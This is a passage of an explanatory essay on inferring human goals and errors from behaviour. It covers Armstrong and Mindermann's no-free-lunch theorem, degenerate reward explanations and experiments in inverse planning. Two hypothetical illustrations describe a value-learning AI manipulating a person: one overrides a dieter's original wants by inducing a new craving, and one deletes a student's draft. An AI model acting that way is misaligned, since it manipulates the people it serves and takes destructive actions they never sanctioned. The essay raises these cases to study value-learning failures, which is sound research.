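An AI looking at Earth could find signs of agents pursuing goals in the same way, from power lines and roads. The essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* builds on this idea by defining an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as harnessing energy. The observer then asks how equally intelligent agents differ. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible and one that wanted staples would both capture the energy of stars and spread through the universe, so an early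 observer would see much the same behaviour from both. The clearest difference would come late in the universe's life, when they manufactured different objects.

Even looking inside an agent may not settle what its utility function is. The essay describes an agent that assigns a value to each state and moves to the best one it can reach. From "start" it can go left or right, where it then stays permanently. The values of "left" and "right" can be any numbers, but the value of "start" must be the larger of the two. An observer can therefore treat the agent as having a utility function over "left" and "right" alone. This is much harder when states form loops or endless chains. A mouse's brain may store something like these values, shaped by learning and evolution, without containing a separate utility function.

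### The committee objection

A more direct approach is to choose the utility function that makes a person look most intelligent. This needs a measure of how well an agent pursues a given goal. Legg and Hutter's measure is a natural starting point:

score(A) = Σ 2^(−K(V)) · U(A, V), summing over the environments V.

Here K(V) is the length of the shortest program that produces environment V, and U(A, V) is the total utility that agent A can expect to collect there. Simple environments therefore count for more. In the original version, the agent receives its utility through a special channel, so the goal is part of the input. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that the method works just as easily with other utility functions. One could then hold the person fixed and look for the utility function on which they score best, correcting for goals so easy that anyone would satisfy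 them.

Committees are a problem for this approach. Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose a plan, and value the possible results as follows.

| Result | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben's plan | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| No decision | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If they agree on the compromise, the approach works well. Their choice maximises the sum of their utilities, and an observer looking for the function behind it could find a mixture of what the two of them want. More generally, if a committee can randomise between policies and picks one where no member could be made better off without making another worse off, its choice maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The more varied the choices it faces, the more precisely the observer can determine that sum.

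Real committees often get stuck. If Ann and Ben both prefer a compromise to no decision, but quarrel and decide nothing, no mixture of their preferences explains the result. The best-fitting utility function might be one that assigns the committee a desire to avoid decisions, which neither of them has. To recover the compromise, an observer would have to work out what they would have agreed to if they had argued better. The search for the best-fitting function was supposed to make this kind of extrapolation unnecessary.

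The mixture can mislead even when the committee works well. Suppose a powerful AI learns to add Ann's and Ben's utilities with equal weight, and then finds a new option worth 20 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The sum is 21, so the AI prefers the new option to the compromise. Ben would not have agreed to it, because he would do better if the committee made no decision.

A single person may be in the same position as the committee, with a wish for security that conflicts with a wish for adventure. Defenders of the approach account for at least some individual errors by modelling irrationality as too little time to think combined with bad initial guesses. For example, a patient is 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works and wants whichever pill will cure her. She sees the result of a clinical trial that favours the conventional pill. When rushed, she can't work out what the trial implies and takes the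 homeopathic pill. Given time, she realises that the trial is a guide to what works and takes the conventional one. A utility function that rewards taking the effective pill explains both choices, so an observer can infer that she would prefer conventional medicine even if she usually takes homeopathic pills.

This reaches beyond her usual behaviour towards something she would endorse, because the observer has assumed that her hurried choices contain the errors and her slower ones reveal her goal. That assumption applies to many kinds of mind, so it is less specific to humans than Lewis's charity. But another observer could say that she likes homeopathy when she is in a hurry. Searching for her goal and her initial guesses together also gives the observer enough freedom to fit almost any behaviour. And reflection may change what people want in ways that depend on what they happen to consider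 first, so more time might not lead to one answer.

### What measures of goal-directedness need

Researchers have since tried to define when a system has goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* summarises a literature review by Adam Shimi, which found that calling behaviour goal-directed is vacuous unless the space of allowed goals is restricted. Any definition of goal-directedness therefore has to answer Hanson's objection.

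One formal measure meets the condition by comparing the cost of a goal with the cost of behaviour that serves it. Let C be a cost that combines the length of a program with the time and memory it needs. For a candidate goal U and a set of beliefs B, find the cheapest policy π* that does at least as well as the agent's own. The agent's goal-directedness is then

g = C(π*) − C(U) − D(B),

for the U and B that make it largest, where D(B) is the cost of departing from a standard simplicity prior over environments. Suppose winning at chess costs 2,000 units to specify, the beliefs cost 500, and the cheapest player of equal strength costs 100,000. Then g is at least 97,500. The trick goal "do exactly what this program does" costs about 100,000 by itself and leaves g at roughly zero. Computing time matters here because "whatever best serves this goal" is a very short description of a policy, though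 it may be hopelessly slow to run.

The measure needs no information about humans, which is probably what Nesov wanted in early 2008. It does need the agent's whole policy and a boundary between the agent's actions and its observations, so someone must first identify the agent. It also needs relative weights for program length, time and memory. A version that ignores time and memory is less sensitive to the choice of programming language than Legg and Hutter's measure. In an awkward language, their measure can give the top score to an agent that repeats a single action for ever because it expects any other to lead to hell.

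It is unclear whether a high score singles out one goal. One hopeful conjecture was that, if an agent is intelligent enough, acting on any goal that explains its behaviour well would serve the other such goals almost equally well. The first formal statement is probably false, though a better version might be true. People are also far from perfect maximisers, so the score depends on how the observer accounts for their mistakes.

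## The proof that simplicity cannot separate goals from errors

Yudkowsky answered Hanson that an observer should believe in a preference only when it helps to predict events and so shortens their description. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that brevity is not a good guide when the agent makes systematic mistakes and the observer has to infer them along with the goals. They proved part of this and argued for the rest, and Nesov's question depends mostly on the unproven part.

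The observer in the proofs knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to every action. It only has to find a planner p and a reward function R that are "compatible" with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π. The proofs assume that π depends only on the current state, but a state can include the person's whole history, so this assumption excludes little.

In a toy example, a dieter lives in a world with only two states, noon and midnight, which alternate whatever she does. In each state she can eat a slice of cake or leave it. She leaves it at noon and eats it at midnight. Most people would say that she wants to keep to her diet and that her willpower fails at night. On this account, R gives 1 for leaving the cake and 0 for eating it, at either hour. The planner p picks the better action at noon but eats the cake at midnight whatever R is. We can call this p and R the sensible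 pair.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The dieter might love cake, hate it or not care about it, and in each case some planner turns the corresponding reward function into her actual behaviour.

Behaviour rules out some planners. A planner that eats cake at every opportunity, whatever the reward function, could never produce her restraint at noon. But any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, and behaviour never rules out a reward function.

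The planner in the proof looks like a cheat because it pays no attention to goals. An observer who wants to forbid it needs some reason to think that people aren't like that, and the policy doesn't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They also express it in terms of probability. How well a reward function explains the behaviour depends on

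P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), summing over the planners p,

where P(p) is the probability the observer gives to planner p before seeing any behaviour. Suppose the observer considers two planners for the dieter, one that always picks the better action and one with weak willpower at midnight. It also considers two reward functions, the diet and a "midnight treat" on which she likes cake at midnight but not at noon. The treat produces her behaviour with either planner, while the diet produces it only with weak willpower. If the observer gives weak willpower a probability of 0.9, her behaviour favours the treat over the diet by only 10 to 9. If the observer gives it 0.01, the same behaviour favours the treat by 100 to 1.

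Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither a rational agent's choices nor its preferences, so it does no harm. Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for a planner that takes better actions more often than worse ones, in a precisely known way. Behaviour then determines the reward only up to an arbitrary number for each state, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without affecting any choice. An unknown planner is a worse problem, because watching the person in more situations may not help. The planner in the proof can match whatever the person does in those situations too.

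### The cost of not knowing the reward

A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Suppose an AI now decides whether the dieter gets each of the two slices. If each slice she avoids is worth 1 and each slice she eats is worth −1, an AI that withholds both earns 2, the maximum, so it has no regret. If the signs are reversed, the same AI earns −2 when it could have earned 2, so its regret is 4, the highest possible in this example. An AI that tosses a coin for each slice earns 0 on average under either reward function, so its average regret is 2.

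No policy does better than the coin in the worst case. Take the reward function R with the largest gap between the best possible total, B, and the worst, W. Whatever the AI does, it gets some total V under R, so its regret is B − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −W and the AI gets −V, so its regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, which is the largest regret any policy can have, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

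*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a robot whose reward signal may be corrupt. If the robot receives high reward in the shower, it can't tell whether showers are good or whether the shower has corrupted the signal. It could bake cakes instead, but that reward might be the corrupt one. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adapted the proof to a person of unknown rationality by treating her behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve her best. One reviewer of the paper's later version saw little novelty in this step. Everitt and colleagues had called their own theorem unsurprising, because allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the true reward.

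The bound is about the worst case, so it means that the dieter's behaviour alone gives an AI no guarantee of doing better. The AI might still do better in her actual case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar two-state example, in which an agent knows only that one of the states is worth being in. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value whichever state is the good one.

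*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends choosing whatever does best under the worst reward function that the feedback leaves open. This is good advice once the feedback has ruled out some reward functions, but the dieter's behaviour has ruled out none, so following it would presumably mean tossing the coin.

### Three explanations nobody would accept

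Theorems like these, known as "no free lunch" theorems, are common in the study of learning. Researchers usually get round them by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to explain why this may not work for goals. They construct three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

The indifferent planner from the proof above goes with a reward function that gives 0 to everything, so the dieter wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the dieter actually does and 0 to anything else, so she wants to do exactly what she does. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's, so the dieter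 always does what she least wants to do.

The numbers in the table are rewards. The last row is the sensible pair with its signs reversed.

| Pair | Noon, leave | Noon, eat | Midnight, leave | Midnight, eat | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Highest at noon, cake at midnight |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves at noon, eats at midnight |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest |
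| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lowest at noon, cake at midnight |

Under all five pairs, the dieter leaves the cake at noon and eats it at midnight. But an AI designed to help her would act differently depending on which pair it assumed. With the sensible pair, it would hide the cake at midnight. With the greedy pair, it would serve cake at midnight and keep it away at noon, and with the anti-greedy pair it would do the opposite. With the reversed pair, it would serve cake at both times, and with the indifferent pair it would have no reason to do anything.

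The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. A full policy includes what the dieter would do after an advert, a drug or brain surgery had changed her. If the AI made her crave something new, she would be rationally pursuing what she now wants according to one compatible pair, but the AI would have overridden her original wants according to another.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI may override people's wants even if it thinks the first description is very unlikely. Suppose the highest value the dieter can get by her original wants is 10, and the AI could make her crave something worth 100 while still leaving her with 9.5 by her original wants. If the AI gives a probability of 0.01 to the new craving being what she really wants, overriding her has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the AI overrides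 her.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. A string of a million sevens has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A million random digits have high complexity because there is almost certainly no program that prints them and is much shorter than the string itself.

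Any program that prints a compatible pair (p, R) can be extended to print three other pairs. One extra instruction runs p on R, which gives π. A few more define a planner that always outputs π and pair it with a reward of 0, which gives the indifferent pair. For the greedy pair, the program instead defines a reward function that checks whether an action matches π, and a planner that searches for the highest reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward then gives the anti-greedy pair. Each conversion takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language. A language is "c-reasonable" if neither these conversions nor sign reversal on its own adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair.

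If the shortest compatible pair takes 10 million bits and c is 500, then each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most 10,000,500 bits, because the conversions can produce it from the shortest pair. Each also takes at least 10 million bits, because it is itself a compatible pair. The same reasoning holds for other values, so the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the shortest. Nothing in the argument depends on the agent being human, so it applies equally to a chess program.

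An observer using Yudkowsky's message-length rule could reject goals like "do whatever this program does", and was free to say that a system had no goals. An AI that has to name a reward function cannot say this, so a pair whose description is barely longer than that of the behaviour alone becomes hard to beat on simplicity. The indifferent pair is one of these, and it amounts to saying that the system has no goals.

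### Reversing the signs

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, but the AI maximises only the reward function, so if it infers −R instead of R, it will minimise R.

In the reversed pair, the dieter wants cake. At noon she mistakenly refuses it. At midnight she would eat it whether or not she wanted it, so her choice matches her goal only by coincidence.

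In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of a pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits, however long the pair is. So even if an AI somehow dismissed all the degenerate pairs and found the sensible one, the reverse of that pair would have nearly the same length.

Even a small difference in complexity matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the reversed pair were always the sensible pair with two minus signs added, the sensible pair would still be more probable by Occam's razor. But reversing either pair gives the other, and it isn't obvious which is the original. A program can describe the dieter as seeking the highest reward or the lowest penalty in about the same number of bits. Which description is shorter may depend on arbitrary features of the programming language.

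Critics have objected that the same argument would wrongly imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, since a physicist could also put two cancelling minus signs into a theory of gravity. But the physicist only needs the theory's predictions, where the signs have already cancelled. An AI that learns a person's values uses R without the planner, so nothing cancels a minus sign in R.

### Is the sensible pair really longer?

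Nothing so far shows that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Perhaps the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour writes down her diet and her weak willpower and then runs one on the other. The indifferent pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few instructions, so Occam's razor would favour the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest pair compatible with a human policy (Conjecture 9). They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

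They first argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information about bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. The pair has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine in this particular person, not just that it exists. From such a pair one could calculate how far the person falls short of the best choice in every state. The degenerate pairs make that calculation trivial, because the indifferent and greedy pairs contain no errors and the anti-greedy pair contains the same error at every step.

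This shows that a reasonable pair has a long description, but a person's behaviour has a very long one too, and the conjecture compares the two lengths. A program that prints both the behaviour and a detailed map of its errors should normally be longer than one that prints only the behaviour, unless the map follows from the behaviour in some simple way. Nobody has found such a way, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

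They next argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. One of their examples is Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of expected utility. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's assessments of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions. If judgements about rationality do depend on the judge, any split of the dieter's policy into goals and errors contains information about whoever made the split that the policy itself doesn't contain.

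The amount of information could be small, though. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a buyer whose bid for chocolate moves towards a random number the auctioneer has just mentioned. The buyer may have an anchoring bias, or may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The auctioneer also calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". A buyer who bids more for milk may prefer it, may prefer dark but be swayed by the nicer word, or may enjoy chocolate more when it has a nicer description. Together, these possibilities give six pairs of preferences and biases that all produce the same bids.

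Picking one pair out of six takes only about 2.6 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. A real person has hundreds of habits, each of which might be a bias or a taste, and a hundred independent choices between the two would take 100 bits. Applying Occam's razor would mean choosing the shorter description every time, but there is no reason to think people would always accept it. Armstrong thinks further experiments on the buyer would not help, because a fully rational buyer with enough peculiar tastes would fit the results equally well.

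The argument from past failure is the weakest. Philosophers have worked on human rationality for thousands of years, and economists have tried to infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. Neither effort has produced a simple, explicit method. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof. Physics is also unfinished, and nobody studying physics or human rationality has searched through all short programs in order of length.

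Critics' best analogy also comes from physics. The history of the universe can be split into initial conditions and laws, and although some splits are degenerate, such as laws that just list everything that happens, most people expect the shortest split to be roughly the true one. That expectation might hold for physics but not for people, because physicists can test the same laws on many different starting points. Nobody can give the dieter a new reward function to see what her planner does with it. Paying her to skip the cake only puts her in a new state, and her policy already covers what she would do there. An observer could compare her with other people and hope that they share a planner and differ only in what they want, but the proof about degenerate pairs applies equally to a single policy for the whole of humanity.

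A better reason to believe the conjecture is that the shortest program for human behaviour may not involve planners and rewards. It might describe a brain and how experience shapes it, without computing anything that corresponds to a goal. An AI that used this program would have to add the split between goals and errors afterwards, and each way of making the split would require extra bits.

The paper's review history is another reason for some caution. The submitted draft used a version of the conjecture as a premise in a formal theorem. One reviewer called this premise strong and unjustified and asked for limits on the size of the constant that c later replaced. The same reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and expected the central claim to hold. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without evidence from humans.

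### Other measures of simplicity

Like message length, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages, because one could build the answer into a language by letting the single symbol 0 stand for the sensible pair and making every other pair require an enormous program. People may have something like this language in their heads, which would explain why "she wants to diet but weakens at night" seems so simple. Armstrong compares this to Thor, who is easier to imagine than Maxwell's equations but is a much more complicated explanation.

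Another proposal is to count computing time as well as length. The greedy pair looks vulnerable to this. To find the action that matches π, the greedy planner has to check every action, and each check runs π again. With a thousand possible actions, it does about a thousand times the necessary work. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind:

Kt is the sum of the length of p, the length of R and the logarithm of the running time. KT uses the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

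With logarithms to base 2, a thousandfold delay adds only about ten bits to Kt, though it could add a lot to KT. But counting time does not help exclude the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes about as long as π itself. Nor does it help exclude the greedy pair if planners may read the program that computes the reward. A modified greedy planner can then recognise a program of the form "compare the action with π", run π once and output the result. It makes the same choices as before in little more time than π takes.

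Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't help either, since a reward of 0 is as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring both to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but an AI could still treat the dieter as indifferent in some states and greedy in others, and adjust the mixture until the complexities matched. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that people propose such rules mainly to escape the theorem.

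The measure of goal-directedness that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of pursuing it does better. It gives a score of roughly zero to trick goals such as the greedy reward function. It would also usually reject a reversed reward function, because almost any simple policy serves that goal at least as well as the person does. It does so by favouring goals that the agent pursues competently. This assumption about the planner is reasonable for people, but it may cause the measure to count a systematic error as a goal.

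Armstrong and Mindermann consider deriving the planner from evolution, by treating apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. They say this seems extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's, which they think is certainly wrong.

### The assumptions people share

The theorem also applies to people trying to understand each other, yet they often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which, by the theorem, must go beyond a preference for simplicity.

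The inference depends on Conjecture 9. If the sensible pair were the shortest, people might agree with one another because they all prefer simple explanations. If the conjecture is true, their agreement must have another source, but that source need not be innate knowledge of every bias. Each person can start from their own case, because they know some of their own wants and regrets from the inside, and other people tell them what counts as a mistake. An AI watching from outside has no such starting point. Agreement doesn't prove that the shared assumptions are correct, although it would be odd to look for human values by a method that disagreed with nearly all human judgement.

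Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one possible normative assumption with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Suppose we can read her algorithm. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 0.5, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below 0.5, she wants to charm him by losing.

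The assumption here is that the way a person reaches a decision is evidence of what she wants. This assumption would answer Nesov only if the AI could tell what the parts of the algorithm mean. In the example, the variables have helpful names such as "win" and "cards", but the parts of a brain have no such labels.

The designers could also let an AI build a purely predictive model of people and then label many episodes in it as cases of wanting something or making a mistake. The AI would form a rough concept from these examples, with some unclear cases at the edges. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the labels are normative assumptions. An AI that already understood human concepts might need very few such assumptions, perhaps only a short instruction to treat a collection of psychology papers as roughly true, though even that would be a hint specific to humans.

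A little extra information doesn't always help. Everitt and colleagues also considered robots that know their reward signal is wrong in only a few states, in an easy environment where they can go anywhere and high rewards are common. They proved that even a robot that reasons carefully about the possible corruption can have nearly the worst possible average regret, as much as 0.95 out of 1 when there are 20 doubtful states. They then turned to feedback that lets the robot learn about one state while it is in another, which would be like asking the dieter at noon what she thinks of her midnight snacks. But at midnight she might say she was being silly at noon, and the AI would need a reason to believe one answer over the other.

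Recent methods for inferring rewards usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes that the agent solves a control problem in which it seeks reward but keeps its choices somewhat random. If people don't behave this way, the method still produces a definite reward function, but one that "need not equal" the agent's real one. The dieter eats her slice of cake at midnight every time, so a method that allowed only for random slips would infer with great confidence that she likes cake at midnight.

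## Inferring goals and errors together from people's choices

To avoid concluding that the dieter likes cake at midnight, an observer has to allow for weak willpower as well as random slips. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have all assumed particular errors of this kind to learn what people want.

### Running a planner backwards

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out the basic method in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). An observer who knows a person's planner can use Bayes' rule to reason from the person's actions back to the goal:

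P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability the observer gives to the goal before watching, and the middle term comes from the planner. A common choice is a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, planner, which takes action a with probability proportional to exp(α·EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility. If α is 0, all actions are equally likely. When α is large, the planner almost always picks the best action.

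Suppose a walker comes to a fork with a café on the left and a doughnut shop on the right. He values one 2 units more than the other, and α is 1, so he turns towards his favourite with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. An observer who starts out thinking either preference equally likely would put the probability that he prefers the café at 0.88 after one left turn and 0.98 after a second.

Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked which of three marked objects each figure was heading for. The answers closely matched the probabilities from the formula. Infants who expect a circle to take the direct route may be making a rougher version of the same inference.

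But random slips are a poor model of many human mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that allows only for random slips may predict the smoking well and still get the person's values wrong.

### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for two systematic errors, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where a higher k means more impatience. Such a person may take 100 dollars now over 110 dollars tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30.

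In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, turns aside shortly before reaching it and eats at a branch of a doughnut chain, even though another branch was closer to her starting point. A perfect planner would not take this route, whether she preferred salad or doughnuts.

Discounting explains it, as an example with invented numbers shows. The café is 7 minutes away and worth 11 to her. The doughnuts are worth 6, and the two branches are 4 and 5 minutes away. With k = 1, the café's discounted value at the start is 11/8 = 1.38, compared with 6/5 = 1.2 for the nearer branch and 6/6 = 1 for the farther one, so she heads for the café. Four minutes later she is one minute from the farther branch and three from the café. The doughnuts are now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 11/4 = 2.75, so she gives in.

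Economists call Alice naive because she did not foresee this. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in, so she takes a quieter 8-minute route that avoids the doughnuts. The café is then worth 11/9 = 1.22 to her at the start, which is still more than 1.2.

If the doughnuts are worth 6 to Alice, the observer can infer from her walk that the café is worth between 9.6 and 12. She would have gone straight to the nearer branch if she valued the café less, and walked past the doughnuts if she valued it more. So although she ate the doughnuts, this one lapse shows that she values the café between 1.6 and 2 times as much.

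The program doesn't know Alice's impatience or even whether she is naive, so it has to infer these too. It considers many possible agents θ, each with its own beliefs, utilities, type, value of k and amount of random noise. For each one, it calculates how likely that agent would be to take the observed actions, and then it applies

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

Before any actions are observed, the method treats all values within set limits as equally likely. It then produces a range of possible explanations, each with a probability. Beth's detour, for instance, could also mean that she wanted noodles, did not know that the noodle shop on her route was closed, and settled for the café. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

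Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by the same person, who twice ate doughnuts and once took a detour to the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, despite the two doughnut meals, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

### Human judges as the standard

To find out whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a taste for the café, and learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open. They then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. The highest-rated explanation for Alice was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth that she avoided it.

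In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for them and the program, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. The program ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in Alice's case.

The three walks give only limited evidence that the program's judgements match people's. Of 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 0.59, but the reported margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The program's 0.59 is also one observer's degree of confidence, not the share of observers who would favour the café. The experiment does show that many people don't simply assume that a person prefers what they chose most often.

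The designers decided which choices could be mistakes, including those caused by temptation or false belief. They took Alice's real preference to be the one she would have without discounting, though Alice might disagree when she is standing outside the doughnut shop. They used human judgments as the standard of success, assuming that people are good at reading others' motives in familiar situations. Evans and colleagues said that finding an alternative to this standard was a priority for later work.

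### Learning the errors instead

Any list of human errors will be incomplete, and assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy it again.

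Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs behaviour. Training can adjust the network until it reproduces a person's choices, and can also work backwards through the network to find the rewards. They needed two assumptions, because the theorem rules out doing this without any.

They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases in different tasks. It also isn't enough, because the network could still treat a skilled person as trying to get the lowest reward. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

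Each task was a random 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Twelve kinds of simulated walker moved around these grids. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation or foresaw it, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve kinds also chose partly at random. The researchers then made the best possible plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward it earned.

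| What the observer assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Walkers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Walkers are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the errors was clearly better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The network in the last row, which had no starting point, predicted a perfect walker's moves on new grids with 72.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started close to optimal. It predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about goals. This is a practical example of what the theorem describes, and it is evidence against the hope that better prediction will eventually reveal what people want.

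The gains came with a drawback, because the neural network was not a very good planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation of rational behaviour, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for perfect walkers, compared with roughly 87 per cent for the learned planners. The exact calculation even did better for all the biased walkers without random noise. Those tasks were easier because a walker who eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, however odd the route. With random noise, the exact calculation recovered as little as 8.7 per cent of the reward.

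The added assumption in these experiments depends on human judgement. In one version, somebody has to supply the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, the designers assume that people are good at getting what they want. That would be risky to assume about smokers, who may keep smoking even though they want to quit.

### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's errors can make their goals easier to infer if the observer knows what the errors are. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, however strong the preference is. A noisily rational person with α = 1 takes tea 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 unit more than coffee, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 units more, so the observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often the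 person takes coffee.

Chan and colleagues changed different parts of the standard equation for optimal planning to simulate people who were, for example, optimistic, impatient or averse to losses. They measured how well a robot with a correct model of each error could infer the rewards in small random worlds. With enough data, the robot could learn more about the rewards from people who made errors of a certain strength than from perfectly rational people. This was true of every kind of error except a distorted sense of gains and losses.

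A driving simulation shows why. The driver wants to merge between two cars and may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges much the same way in either case. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road. Chan and colleagues used four possible rewards and scored a robot that watched the driver by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the true reward. Guessing scores 1.386. The robot scored 1.383 after watching the far-sighted driver, so it learned almost nothing. It scored 0.690 after watching the most short-sighted driver, which is about as good as narrowing four possibilities to two.

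Alice's lapse is informative for the same reason. But the advantage depends on a good model of the error. When the simulated people erred systematically and the robot assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than its starting guesses. If it assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength, it usually still did better than by assuming noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues simulated people partly because they could not have checked their answers for real people without knowing what those people wanted. If they had used a mistaken theory of error to find that out, the check would have been wrong too. In a simulation, the programmer specifies the goal first, so there is a fact about which choices are mistakes. Nobody has specified such a goal for a real person, so Nesov's AI would have nothing to check its answer against.

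### A slightly wrong theory of error

Any real theory of people's errors will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in the theory distorts the inferred goals. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions would still let an observer with unlimited data infer the right goals.

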